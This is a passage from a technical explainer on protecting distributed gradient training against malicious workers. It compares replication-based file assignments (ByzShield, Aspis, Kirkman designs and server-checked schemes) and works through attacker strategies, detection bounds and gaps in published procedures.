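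*New and Explicit Constructions of Unbalanced Ramanujan Bipartite Graphs* (Burnwal, Sinha and Vidyasagar, 2019) gives the construction. For a prime p and another number m, it builds a matrix from p × p blocks, arranged in p rows and m columns. The block in row a and column b, both counted from 0, is an identity matrix with its ones shifted cyclically by ab places.

If m is at most p, the columns can represent mp workers and the rows p² files, with m copies of each file. The shifts follow the same rule as the Latin squares, and the columns of the file grid form one of the classes. When the load is prime and each file has three copies, the assignment is the same as ByzShield's Latin-square assignment except for the numbering.

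Exchanging the roles of rows and columns gives p² workers, each with m files, and p copies of each file. With p = m = 5, for example, 25 workers handle 25 files with five copies each. The Latin-square version doesn't allow this because it requires r ≤ l − 1. Choosing m as a larger multiple of p doesn't make attacks harder. A shift by p places leaves a block unchanged, so the additional files go to the same workers as earlier ones, as if the server had cut each file into smaller pieces.

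In these recipes, the number of workers depends on primes, but large random graphs with fixed l and r also tend to be Ramanujan graphs, according to Burnwal and colleagues. *Existence and polynomial time construction of biregular, bipartite Ramanujan graphs* (2021) deals with constructing Ramanujan graphs for all degrees l and r, and says that an almost-Ramanujan graph is often good enough in practice.

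### A floor that no assignment can get below

Suppose all files are the same size, r different workers hold each one, and q attackers are chosen at random. However the files are assigned, the chance that at least r′ of a given file's holders are attackers is the same hypergeometric probability P as for random groups. It depends only on K, q and r, because every set of r workers is equally likely to contain a majority of attackers.

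The average distortion over all possible sets of attackers is therefore P for every assignment, which is why groups and Latin squares both averaged 8.1% with three attackers. The worst set must distort at least as much as the average, so under plain voting no assignment with the same K, q and r can have a worst case below P.

For 15 workers and three copies, there are 455 possible sets of holders for a file. Those with at least two attackers number

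C(q, 2) · (15 − q) + C(q, 3)

which gives 13, 37, 70, 110, 155 and 203 for two to seven attackers. As fractions of 455, these are the averages given earlier for randomly chosen attackers in groups, from 2.9% to 44.6%.

With only 25 files, no assignment can reach the floor exactly. Two attackers distort 0.71 files on average, so some pair must distort at least one. Three attackers distort 2.03 on average, so some set of three must distort at least three. ByzShield's worst cases for two and three attackers are one and three files, so no other assignment with 25 equal files can improve on them. Six attackers distort 8.5 files on average, so another assignment might improve on ByzShield's worst case of 12, but none can go below nine.

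The gap between ByzShield's worst case and the floor narrows in large clusters. If a share α of the workers are attackers, the floor for three copies approaches 3α² − 2α³, while ByzShield's worst case is at most 3α². With 10% attackers, these are 2.8% and 3% of files. With five copies the gap may be much wider, because the floor falls to about 0.9% while the upper bound from counting pairs of attackers is 3.3%. Winning a vote then takes three attackers, but the assignment controls only how many files any two workers share.

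### One file for every set of workers

Assigning one file to every possible set of r workers reaches the floor exactly. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy introduced this assignment in *Aspis*. With 15 workers and three copies of each file, there are 455 files. Each worker holds 91 of them, and any two workers share 13.

All sets of q attackers are equivalent under this assignment, since renumbering the workers turns any one of them into any other. They all distort the same number of files, so the worst case equals the average. An adversary gains nothing from knowing the assignment. With plain voting, seven attackers distort 44.6% of the files, which is still less than the 46.7% without replication. (The fractions published for *Aspis* are lower than the floor because its server also compares workers' answers to detect attackers.)

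The disadvantage is the number of files. Each worker still processes a fifth of the batch, but it must return 91 gradient vectors instead of five, and the batch must contain at least 455 samples. In their experiments with 15 workers, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy used batches of 1,365 or 14,560 pictures for this assignment and 480 for groups. Konstantinidis and colleagues warn that such large batches can slow training and make the model worse on new data. The number of files rises to 1,330 for 21 workers and would be 14,190 for 45.

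Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore used balanced incomplete block designs in Aspis+, a version with smaller batches. In such a design, every pair of workers shares the same number of files, but not every set of r workers shares a file. Their smallest example is the Fano plane, with seven workers and seven files. Three workers hold each file, and every two workers share exactly one file.

A similar design exists for 15 workers. In 1850 Thomas Kirkman asked how 15 schoolgirls could walk in rows of three for seven days so that no two walked together twice. A solution has 35 rows, and every pair of girls shares exactly one. With workers as the girls and files as the rows, each worker has seven files, and q attackers can distort at most q(q − 1)/2 of the 35.

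| Attackers | Every set of three, 455 files | Kirkman's design, 35 files | ByzShield, 25 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 8.6% | 12% |
| 4 | 15.4% | at most 17.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 24.2% | at most 28.6% | 32% |
| 6 | 34.1% | at most 42.9% | 48% |
| 7 | 44.6% | at most 60% | 56% |

For up to four attackers, Kirkman's design comes close to the lower bound with seven vectors per worker instead of 91. ByzShield does slightly worse in this range because workers from the same square share no files, so workers from different squares must share more. The adversary exploits this by picking attackers from different squares.

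The gap between the first two columns of percentages grows with the number of attackers, although both assignments have the same second eigenvalue, 2/7 (ByzShield's is 1/3). The eigenvalue reflects how many files pairs of workers share, but not how often three attackers hold the same file. When every set of three workers shares a file, six attackers hold all three copies of 20 files, though two copies of each would be enough to win the vote. In Kirkman's design, an adversary can try to choose six workers no three of whom share a file, so that every pair of attackers distorts a different file.

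## Comparing answers to identify attackers

A vote on one file ignores what the same workers returned for other files. Suppose there are at most two attackers, and workers 1 and 2 outvote worker 3 on one file, worker 4 on another and worker 5 on a third. If worker 1 were honest, workers 3, 4 and 5 would all be attackers, which would exceed the limit of two. So worker 1 is an attacker, and the same reasoning applies to worker 2. Aspis, which Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy presented at a conference in 2022, compares all workers in this way at every step.

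Its assignment has one file for every possible set of r workers, so the server can compare every worker's answers with every other worker's to identify attackers.

### The agreement graph

The server records its comparisons in an agreement graph. Each worker is a point, and an edge joins two workers if they returned equal gradients for every file they share.

If honest copies always match, every missing edge involves at least one attacker. With at most q attackers, the server can draw two conclusions:

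- An honest worker disagrees only with attackers, so with at most q others. A worker who disagrees with more than q others is exposed as an attacker.
- The honest workers form a clique, which is a set of workers who are all joined to one another. This clique has at least K − q members. If the largest clique in the graph has exactly K − q members and no other is as large, it must be the honest set.

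The server looks for groups of at most q workers whose dishonesty would explain every disagreement. If there is only one such group, its members are the attackers.

Once the server has identified the honest workers, it averages one honest worker's gradient for each file instead of voting, so attackers gain nothing from holding two of a file's three copies. If the graph has two or more largest cliques, the server takes a majority vote for each file and then the median of the winning gradients.

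Finding the largest clique in a graph is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every graph. This was not an obstacle in simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues with 100 workers and three copies of each file. Counting the agreements to build the graph took about four seconds, and listing all the cliques that can't be extended took about 0.05 seconds.

### Careless attackers

Attackers who lie on every file they hold disagree with all K − q honest workers. Because attackers are a minority, K − q is more than q, so the server exposes all of them. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy point out that matching each other's lies doesn't help these attackers, because the clique they form has only q members.

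In an example with seven workers and 35 files, each file is copied to three workers, and workers 1, 2 and 3 are the attackers. If they corrupt the gradient of every file they hold, each of them disagrees with workers 4, 5, 6 and 7, which is one more than the limit of three. The honest workers form the only clique of four. The server then has an honest copy of every file except the one assigned to workers 1, 2 and 3.

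It leaves that file out and averages the other 34 gradients, all of which are true. The file is lost, but it isn't distorted, because no false gradient enters the update. In general, careless attackers cause the loss of C(q, r) files. The published distortion figures count these files as distorted, which makes careless attacks look slightly more harmful than they are. (They also list one such file for two attackers among 15 workers, although two attackers can't hold all three copies of a file.)

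Attackers can still be identified if they lie only on files where they can win the vote. Every two attackers share a file with each honest worker, so if they lie on all of these files, they again disagree with every honest worker.

### Careful attackers

To escape, the attackers must limit the number of workers they contradict. They can agree on a set of q honest workers as their victims and lie only on files that no other honest worker holds. In the example with seven workers, let the victims be workers 4, 5 and 6. The agreement graph is then as follows, with a plus sign for each pair that always agrees and a minus sign for each pair that doesn't:

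```
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
1    .  +  +  -  -  -  +
2    +  .  +  -  -  -  +
3    +  +  .  -  -  -  +
4    -  -  -  .  +  +  +
5    -  -  -  +  .  +  +
6    -  -  -  +  +  .  +
7    +  +  +  +  +  +  .
```

Workers 1, 2, 3 and 7 form one clique, and workers 4, 5, 6 and 7 form another of the same size. No worker disagrees with more than three others. Either workers 1, 2 and 3 sent false answers or workers 4, 5 and 6 did, and the server would receive the same data either way. No method that only compares the answers can tell which group was false, so the server has to take a majority vote.

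| Workers who hold the file | Files | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The three attackers | 1 | False |
| Two attackers and one victim | 9 | False |
| Two attackers and worker 7 | 3 | True, because the attackers don't dare to lie |
| At most one attacker | 22 | True |

The attackers distort 10 of the 35 files. Under plain voting they would also have distorted the three files they share with worker 7, for a total of 13.

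The server could do better than vote here. Worker 7 belongs to both cliques, so it is honest whichever side is lying, and all its gradients are true. With 15 workers and three careful attackers, nine workers belong to both cliques, and together they hold 435 of the 455 files. The server could average those 435 gradients and leave out the 20 files in doubt. Attackers can prevent this by lying less. If only two of the three contradict anyone, any of the remaining workers might be the third attacker, so the server can't be certain that any particular worker is honest.

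### The most that careful attackers can distort

Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that the attackers in Aspis can distort at most ½ · C(2q, r) files. The proof assumes that the server ignores the answers of exposed workers and that a gradient wins the vote only if at least r′ of the remaining copies match it.

Take a distorted file, and let j be the number of attackers who returned the false gradient that won, so that j is at least r′. The file's other r − j workers returned something else, so each of them disagrees with all j of these attackers. An attacker who isn't exposed disagrees with at most q workers. Once the j attackers are fixed, there are therefore at most q candidates for the other r − j places, and each set of r workers has only one file. This gives

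distorted files ≤ Σ C(q, j) · C(q, r − j), with the sum running from j = r′ to r

The sum counts the ways to choose r workers from two sets of q workers each so that most come from the first set. There are C(2q, r) ways to choose r workers from the two sets combined. Because r is odd, one set always supplies the majority, and by symmetry each set does so in half of the cases. The sum is therefore ½ · C(2q, r).

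Careful attackers can reach this number by distorting every file whose holders are all attackers or victims, with attackers in the majority.

For 15 workers and three copies of each file, the next table compares this bound with plain voting on the same 455 files. It also shows how many files the server would lose to careless attackers, and ByzShield's worst case.

| Attackers | Plain voting, files distorted | Aspis, careful attackers | As a share of all files | Aspis, careless attackers, files lost | ByzShield |
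|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 0.4% | 0 | 4% |
| 3 | 37 | 10 | 2.2% | 1 | 12% |
| 4 | 70 | 28 | 6.2% | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 110 | 60 | 13.2% | 10 | 32% |
| 6 | 155 | 110 | 24.2% | 20 | 48% |
| 7 | 203 | 182 | 40.0% | 35 | 56% |

With three attackers, comparing answers reduces the number of corrupted files from 37 to 10, but with seven it makes little difference. Under plain voting, two attackers can outvote any honest worker. Careful attackers can outvote only their victims, who can be three of the 12 honest workers when there are three attackers, but seven of the eight when there are seven.

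Dividing the bound by the number of files gives

distorted files / f ≤ (q/K) · (2q − 1)/(K − 1) · … · (2q − r + 1)/(K − r + 1)

All the factors after q/K are below 1 when attackers are a minority, so the distortion is always lower than without replication. In a large cluster where a share α of the workers are attackers, the bound approaches ½ · (2α)^r. With three copies and 10% attackers, the bound is 0.4%, well below the minimum of 2.8% for plain voting, because attackers must return correct gradients for most of the files where they could control the majority vote.

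### Two gaps in the published procedure

In the published procedure, the server accepts any unique largest clique as the honest set, whatever its size. Attackers can exploit this by contradicting fewer honest workers. Suppose attackers 1, 2 and 3 contradict only workers 4 and 5. The attackers then form a clique of five with workers 6 and 7, while the honest workers form a clique of only four. The server therefore labels workers 4 and 5 as attackers and accepts the other five as honest.

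It now accepts a false gradient for every file that neither worker 6 nor worker 7 holds, even if only one of the file's workers is an attacker. With 15 workers, four attackers with three victims can distort 34 files this way, which exceeds the bound of 28. Seven attackers with six victims can distort 266, compared with 203 under plain voting.

The number of false gradients hardly matters in this case. After a successful detection, the server treats all the remaining gradients as true, so it takes a plain average instead of a median. One false gradient is then enough to give the attackers control of the update.

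The server can fix this problem by accepting a clique only if it has exactly K − q members and is the only one of that size. If the largest clique is bigger, it might include attackers, and the server should take a majority vote.

The second gap is in the fallback vote. Konstantinidis and colleagues write that the server can eliminate an exposed worker at once, but their pseudocode takes the vote over all r copies, including those from exposed workers. Attackers can therefore let some of their group be exposed without losing those workers' votes. Suppose 3 of 15 workers are attackers. Attacker 1 contradicts only worker 4, while attackers 2 and 3 contradict every honest worker. The 12 honest workers form a clique, but so do attacker 1 and the 11 honest workers other than worker 4. Because the two cliques are the same size, the server resorts to the vote, and attackers 2 and 3 still take part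 although both are exposed.

They win the 12 files that the two of them share with one honest worker. The three attackers also win the file they share, and attacker 1 and one of the others outvote worker 4 on two more. The attack therefore distorts 15 files instead of 10. If the server ignores exposed workers and still requires r′ matching copies, this attack distorts no files. Files with an honest majority are unaffected, because their honest workers supply enough copies on their own.

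### Smaller batches with block designs

The drawback of Aspis is that it requires 455 files per batch and 91 gradients per worker. In August 2022, Konstantinidis and colleagues introduced Aspis+, which needs much smaller batches but assumes weaker attackers. These attackers are workers that an adversary picks at random. They stay the same for a number of steps and return false gradients only for files where they are a majority.

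Aspis+ assigns files with block designs, in which every two workers share the same number of files, λ. In the Fano plane, λ is 1:

| File | Workers |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 7 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |
| D | 3, 4, 5 |
| E | 2, 5, 7 |
| F | 1, 5, 6 |
| G | 3, 6, 7 |

Aspis would split the batch into 35 files for these workers and give each worker 15 files, compared with three in the Fano plane design. Konstantinidis and colleagues used designs with 35 files for 15 workers and 100 files for 25 workers in their experiments.

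The disadvantage is that a single step now provides little evidence. If workers 1 and 2 are the attackers, they share only file A, so they outvote only worker 3. With q = 2, one disagreement isn't enough to identify any attacker. Repeating the same assignment wouldn't help, because the same two workers would outvote worker 3 every time.

The server therefore renumbers the workers at random before each step and keeps a record of disagreements over a window of several steps. The agreement graph starts each window with all its edges. After t steps, two workers still have an edge between them only if they have agreed λt times, which means on every file they have shared so far. Konstantinidis and colleagues give an example with the Fano plane:

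| Step | File that the attackers share | Worker they outvote | Workers each attacker has contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 5 | 3 |

After the third step, both attackers have disagreed with more than two workers, so the server exposes them. For the rest of the window, it ignores their answers and uses a copy from another worker. If exposed workers hold all the copies of a file, the server leaves that file out.

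Detection can take longer because the attackers may outvote the same worker twice. Each step picks one of the five honest workers at random, so reaching three different ones takes an average of 1 + 5/4 + 5/3, or about 3.9, steps.

### How long detection takes

In experiments with two or four attackers among 15 workers, and with seven or nine among 25, the server identified all the attackers within five steps. A new random set of attackers replaced the old one every 50 steps, so the changes didn't line up with the server's 15-step windows.

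Five steps is about what one would expect. Two attackers among 15 workers take 3.3 steps to expose on average, and more than five in only 0.6% of windows. Larger groups do not necessarily take longer. Each attacker shares a file with every other attacker at each step, so it can contradict up to q − 1 honest workers per step, and the limit is q. Two steps can therefore be enough to expose a group of three or more.

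Random groups of three provide evidence much more slowly (about 38 steps in the earlier example with 45 workers), because two attackers only occasionally land in the same group.

The server clears its record at the end of each window, so it must detect any remaining attackers again. With windows of 15 steps and detection after five, attackers can go undetected in a third of all steps. Longer windows would reduce this share but would also keep a repaired machine excluded for longer. If the attackers change during a window, the server may flag more than q workers. It then excludes only the q it flagged most recently.

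The experiments don't include attackers who adapt to the record. Such attackers could pick q victims at the start of a window and lie only on files whose other holders are all victims or fellow attackers, so none of them would exceed the limit. Because the server renumbers the workers at random, the holders of each file are a random set of three. Three careful attackers among 15 workers would therefore distort 10/455, or 2.2%, of the files on average, the same share as in Aspis. Konstantinidis and colleagues leave the worst case for Aspis+ outside the scope of their paper.

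### Attackers who change at every step

Aspis examines each step separately, so its bound holds even if the adversary picks new attackers every time. But careful attackers can distort the same number of files again at the next step, because the server never identifies them.

In Aspis+, an adversary who can change which workers it controls may even use the record of disagreements to get honest workers excluded. For example, with the Fano plane and two attackers, workers 1 and 2 outvote worker 3 in the first step. The adversary then releases them and takes over another pair that shares a file with worker 3, such as workers 4 and 5. After two steps, worker 3 has disagreed with four others, and the server excludes it as an attacker. The random renumbering doesn't prevent this, because worker 3 always shares files with three separate pairs, and at least one of these pairs includes neither worker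 1 nor worker 2.

Methods that identify attackers without replication depend even more on past behaviour. An attacker who returns a plausible but slightly biased gradient may be impossible to recognise in a single step. According to *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), such an attacker's total deviation grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random deviations grow only with the square root of that number. A server that adds up each worker's deviations can therefore eventually identify the attacker, provided that the same worker is the attacker throughout. Rules without memory, such as Krum, only require a limit on the number of attackers at each step.

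*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) cites a proof that convergence is unattainable if the attackers change at every step. It also warns that a long memory becomes unreliable when workers switch between honest and malicious behaviour, because past misbehaviour still affects how the server treats a worker that has become honest. The paper's method has a much shorter memory. In a run of T steps, it tolerates on the order of √T changes while learning almost as fast as the best methods do against fixed attackers.

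That proof applies to workers who don't share files. With 2q + 1 copies of every file, the server can recover the exact gradient at each step without using information from earlier steps, however often the attackers change. If there are fewer copies, the difficulty remains for files on which the attackers win the vote.

### Later methods

*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, a more recent paper, describes how to use the same disagreements to expose workers who haven't exceeded the limit themselves. Suppose there are at most four attackers and six workers hold a file. Two of them return one value and the other four return another. If the two are right, the other four are attackers, and everyone else in the cluster must be honest. But if one of the two also disagrees with a seventh worker on a different file, there would have to be a fifth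 attacker. So the two were wrong, and the server exposes both, although one has contradicted only four workers.

*SENTINEL* (2026) avoids replication in training where each worker computes some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next worker. Duplicating all the computation would guarantee detection but slow training down, so the method compares the signals passed between workers with running averages of earlier signals. It looks for unusual behaviour, whereas under replication, two different answers for the same file prove that at least one worker is wrong.

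Comparison is harder when each worker sends a different weighted sum of its gradients, as in DRACO's cyclic code. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the totals calculated from different groups of workers. In its smallest example, three workers each compute two of three gradients, and the server can calculate the total from any two correct answers. If worker 3 adds an error e to its answer, the server gets the true total plus e from workers 1 and 3, and the true total plus 2e from workers 2 and 3. These results match only if e is zero. A mismatch proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the server can't identify the attacker by majority vote because only two workers compute each gradient. It therefore asks for smaller and smaller partial sums until it has traced the disagreement to a single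 gradient, which it then computes itself.

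## Fewer copies, with the server checking disputed files

In Jain and colleagues' scheme, the server settles a dispute by computing one gradient itself. If it can do this for a few files in each step, it can recover the exact gradient with q + u copies of each file, where u is any whole number from 1 to q, instead of the 2q + 1 copies that voting alone needs.

With q + u copies, at least u of the workers who hold a file are honest. A value with fewer than u supporters must therefore be false, and a value with more than q supporters must be true. If all the copies match, the gradient is true, because even for u = 1 there are more copies than attackers. An honest worker will therefore contradict any attackers who distort a file's gradient. The most attackers can do is create a dispute that counting can't settle, in which each value has between u and q supporters.

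This fails with only q copies, because the attackers could hold every copy of a file and agree on a false gradient, and the server would detect no dispute.

### One computation for every u attackers

*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* is a 2025 paper by Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran. It describes a simple protocol:

1. If fewer than u workers support a value, the server exposes them as attackers and ignores all their other answers.
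2. If a file still has two or more values, the server computes the file's gradient and exposes everyone who returned a different one.
3. The server repeats these steps until no disputes are left.

A false value that survives the first step was reported by at least u workers, all of them attackers. Each computation therefore exposes at least u attackers, so the server needs at most ⌊q/u⌋ computations. The table shows the trade-off for ten attackers.

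| Copies of each file | u | Server computations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 or 15 | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 16 to 20 | 6 to 10 | 1 |
| 21 | 11 | 0 |

Adding the 12th copy halves the server's work, but adding the 17th to 20th doesn't reduce it. The number of copies can be even because the server doesn't rely on a majority.

The honest workers can be a minority of the cluster. Hofmeister and colleagues, who introduced this kind of scheme, calculate its traffic for a cluster of ten workers with five to nine attackers. With nine attackers, the one honest worker's results conflict with every false gradient, and the server computes at most nine gradients itself.

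The workers' load falls less. With q + 1 copies, each worker computes about half as much as in DRACO. If 10% of the workers are attackers, a cluster of any size can compute gradients at most ten times as fast as one worker, compared with at most five times for DRACO.

### Three explanations for the same answers

Rajesh and colleagues show with an attack that the server sometimes can't manage with fewer than ⌊q/u⌋ computations. In their example, q = 4 and u = 2, so each file has six copies. There are eight workers and six files:

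| File | Workers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Workers 3, 4, 5 and 6 are the attackers. Workers 3 and 4 return the same false gradient for file 2, and workers 5 and 6 do so for file 3. They answer truthfully on everything else. On file 2, the server sees workers 3 and 4 disagree with workers 2, 5, 6 and 7. On file 3, it sees workers 5 and 6 disagree with workers 3, 4, 7 and 8. Every value has at least two supporters and none has more than four, so counting settles neither dispute. Three sets of four attackers could have produced these answers:

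- Workers 3, 4, 5 and 6, as described.
- Workers 2, 5, 6 and 7, if all four lied about file 2 and workers 5 and 6 also lied about file 3.
- Workers 3, 4, 7 and 8, if all four lied about file 3 and workers 3 and 4 also lied about file 2.

A majority vote would get both files right in the first case, but it would get one file wrong in each of the others.

Suppose the server computes the gradient for file 2 and finds that workers 3 and 4 returned false gradients. Two attackers are left, and workers 5 and 6 now disagree with workers 7 and 8 on file 3. Either pair could be the attackers, so the server must compute the gradient for file 3 too. It needs two computations, which is ⌊4/2⌋.

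The attackers have to divide the false gradients between them. If workers 3 and 4 had returned false gradients for both files, workers 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 would have disagreed with them. That is more than q workers, so the server could have identified both attackers from the agreement graph without computing any gradients itself.

To force k computations in this way, the adversary needs k files that the same uk workers all hold. It makes these workers attackers and has a different group of u lie about each file. After c computations, the server has identified cu attackers. On each remaining disputed file, u workers disagree with q − cu others. Either side could be lying, because q − cu attackers are still unidentified. The adversary can force min(k*, ⌊q/u⌋) computations, where k* is the largest k for which the assignment contains such files.

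### What overlapping assignments gain

In a group assignment, the attack works whenever a group has at least ⌊q/u⌋ files. A cyclic assignment can make it harder, because t consecutive files have only q + u − t + 1 workers in common. For a cluster with λ times as many files as workers, Rajesh and colleagues give

k* = ⌊(q + u + 1) / (u + 1/λ)⌋

With ten attackers, 11 copies of each file and as many files as workers, k* is 6, so the adversary can force the server to do only six computations instead of ten. The paper's improved protocol achieves this number. The server computes the file with the most disagreement first and, where possible, uses deductions across files to expose attackers.

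The advantage shrinks as the number of files grows, because more files then go to exactly the same workers. In this example, it disappears when there are five times as many files as workers. With 13 copies, there is no advantage even at λ = 1.

A server that can divide the batch as it likes saves work by using smaller files, even though it computes more of them. Six files out of K contain 6/K of the batch, while ten files out of 5K contain only 2/K. But smaller files increase traffic, because the workers return a separate vector for each file.

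A second version of the protocol reduces this traffic. For each file, one worker sends the gradient and the others report only whether they agree with it. If the sender is an attacker, the server may have to ask another worker for the gradient. In the example with six files, the workers send at most eight vectors instead of 36. This count excludes traffic from the server to the workers, who must receive the proposed gradient, or some fingerprint of it, before they can agree.

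### When the server needs only the total

Rajesh and colleagues designed their protocol for tasks in which the server needs every result separately. In training, the server needs only the sum of the gradients, so a worker can send one vector for all its files. Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues had already used this in their 2023 paper *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding*. The server forms groups of q + u workers, and each worker returns the sum over its group's files. The size of this message doesn't depend on the number of files, so a file can be as small as one sample.

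If two workers in a group return different totals, the server uses binary search to trace the difference to a single file. Suppose a group has four files whose gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some coordinate. The honest worker returns a total of 10, and the attacker returns 2.

- The server asks for the sum over files 1 and 2, and both workers answer 3. They must therefore disagree about files 3 and 4, whose sum is 7 according to one and −1 according to the other.
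- The server asks about file 3, and both answer 3. They must therefore disagree about file 4, which is 4 or −4.
- The server computes file 4 and exposes the attacker.

(The paper has 8 and 5 instead of 7 and 4, an arithmetic slip.) The attacker answered both questions truthfully but was still caught, because once it has sent a false total, it must disagree with the honest worker about at least one of the two halves of the files at every stage.

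The whole search needs only one coordinate in which the totals differ. At each stage, one worker sends a number and the other replies with one bit to accept or reject it.

With u > 1, several workers may support each total, and the server picks one from each side for the search. An attacker could send the true total, get picked and then lie during the search, so exposing that attacker doesn't prove that the others on its side are attackers. The server therefore asks all the workers on both sides whether they support the final disputed value. It computes the file only if at least u accept the value and at least u reject it. Each computation exposes at least u attackers, as in the simple protocol. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that no scheme with this group assignment can guarantee fewer than ⌊q/u⌋ computations.

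They give an example with ten attackers, one group, 10,000 files and a model with a million parameters stored in 16 bits each. With u = 1 the group has 11 workers, while DRACO needs 21, so the total traffic from workers to the server is 48% lower. The server computes at most ten gradients, compared with 10,000 for each worker. By their formula, the searches add at most about 2,400 bits, which is negligible next to the two megabytes of a single gradient. (No scheme with as few copies and server computations could do it in fewer than about 111 bits, because the server has to learn which ten files to compute.)

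The searches may take a long time, though. Each one needs up to 29 rounds of messages, and ten attackers can force ten searches, or up to 290 rounds, in one training step. If the attackers are always the same machines, the server can exclude them afterwards, so the delay happens only once. An adversary who controls different workers at each step could cause the delay every time.

If up to u′ workers are too slow to answer, where u′ is less than u, the limit on the server's computations rises to ⌊q/(u − u′)⌋. With four attackers and u = 2, one missing worker raises the limit from two to four.

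Jain and colleagues extended the method to any assignment in which every file has the same number of copies. Their comparison of totals needs q + 1 different sets of workers, and they prove that with fewer sets it could miss a lie. The extension needs up to q + 1 − u server computations, which is six for ten attackers and 15 copies, compared with two for groups. They left open whether adding copies could reduce the server's computations as much as it does for groups.

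All these searches assume exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, subtracting the first half of a sum from the total can give a slightly different result from adding up the second half. The server could then find a small discrepancy in an honest worker's answers and mistake that worker for an attacker. Hofmeister and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting gradients to a finite set of values, and Jain and colleagues leave numerical stability outside the scope of their paper.

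### Adding copies only after a disagreement

The server can also give disputed files to more workers instead of computing them itself. In a scheme that Gupta and Vaidya call reactive redundancy, it first gives each file to q + 1 workers. If their answers differ, it gives the file to q more. A majority of the 2q + 1 copies then determines the true gradient and identifies the workers that returned a wrong one, which the server permanently removes. Each dispute removes at least one Byzantine worker, so disputes can occur in at most q steps of the run, and q + 1 copies are enough in all the others.

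This still means computing every gradient q + 1 times, even when every worker is honest. With Gupta and Vaidya's random checks, most steps use only one copy of each gradient. After the workers have answered, the server has other workers compute the additional copies with probability v, so attackers can't know in advance whether there will be a check.

Gupta and Vaidya measure efficiency as the number of gradients used in the update divided by the number that the workers compute. They assume pessimistically that every check takes 2q + 1 copies, so the expected efficiency is at least

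(1 − v) + v/(2q + 1) = 1 − v · 2q/(2q + 1)

For five attackers and checks in 10% of steps, this efficiency is 91%. But it is an average of the efficiencies of individual steps, so it understates the total computation. Nine steps out of ten use one copy and the tenth can use 11, so the workers may compute an average of two gradients for each one the server uses. The average number of copies is 1 + vq if there are no disputes and at most 1 + 2vq if every check leads to one. The table gives these figures for five attackers.

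| Steps checked | Expected efficiency, at least | Average copies, no disputes | Average copies, dispute at every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 6 | 11 |
| 10% | 91% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 99% | 1.05 | 1.1 |

Disputes can occur in at most q steps, so the average over a long run is close to the figure without disputes. Even so, checking 10% of steps takes a third of the workers' computation.

An attacker can send more false gradients before it is caught if the server checks less often. If the server checks 10% of steps, an average of nine false gradients go undetected before the attacker is caught, and if it checks 1%, the average is 99. Sending false gradients less often delays the attacker's exposure but doesn't change these averages. At the start of a run with 10% of steps checked, if five attackers each independently send false gradients in half of all steps, 87% of the updates contain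 a false gradient.

So the guarantee is weaker than DRACO's, although Gupta and Vaidya also call it exact. They mean that training eventually converges to a minimum of the loss, even if some steps don't use the true gradient. They argue that SGD converges from any starting point, so early false updates do no lasting harm once the attackers are gone. This is less reassuring for neural networks, whose losses can have many minima of different quality. One huge false update could still ruin the model.

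Gupta and Vaidya suggest checking more often when the loss is high, to balance computation against risk. Their formula, applied to five attackers who lie half of the time, has the server check 91% of steps at a loss of 2.3, typical of an untrained ten-class classifier, and 11% at a loss of 0.1. The server has to guess how often the attackers lie, and attackers who know the formula can wait to lie until the loss is low. Other suggestions are to check outlying gradients more often and to have the server compute the checked gradients itself.

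Removing workers doesn't help if attackers control different workers at each step. The server would keep removing machines that might have been honest in the next step, until it ran out of workers.

### Attackers who want their answers accepted

Open computing networks, which anyone can join to earn money, may have neither an honest majority nor a server that can compute gradients. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) study machine learning on such networks in *Game of Coding*, where a blockchain program with very little computing power typically acts as the server. They instead assume that attackers want the server to accept their answers, because a worker whose answer is rejected earns no reward and cannot influence the result.

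In the basic version, every worker reports a single number. Honest reports differ from the true value by at most Δ, for example because of rounding. The server accepts the reports if the largest and smallest differ by at most ηΔ, and then uses their midpoint as its estimate. The factor η is at least 2 because two honest reports can be 2Δ apart.

If at least one worker is honest, the error of an accepted estimate is at most (1 + η/2)Δ, because the honest report is within Δ of the truth and within ηΔ/2 of the midpoint. This bound holds whatever the attackers want, but the assumption about their motives matters for acceptance, since a single attacker can always force a rejection by sending an outlying number.

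The server announces η first, and the attackers then choose the lies that benefit them most. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues calculate the outcome for several pairs of payoffs, with one honest worker and Δ = 1. In the table, A is the probability of acceptance and M is the mean squared error of accepted estimates.

| Server's payoff | Attackers' payoff | Best η | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25A − M | log M + ¾ log A | 6.75 | 81% | 10.07 |
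| A/√M | log M + ¼ log A | 3.75 | 21% | 6.52 |
| A − M | log M + ¼ log(A + 0.3) | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the first example, a strict threshold of 2 would reduce M to 2.10, but the server would accept only 37% of the results. The server does better by its own measure with a looser threshold, but the typical error is then about 3.2, more than three times the largest error an honest worker can make.

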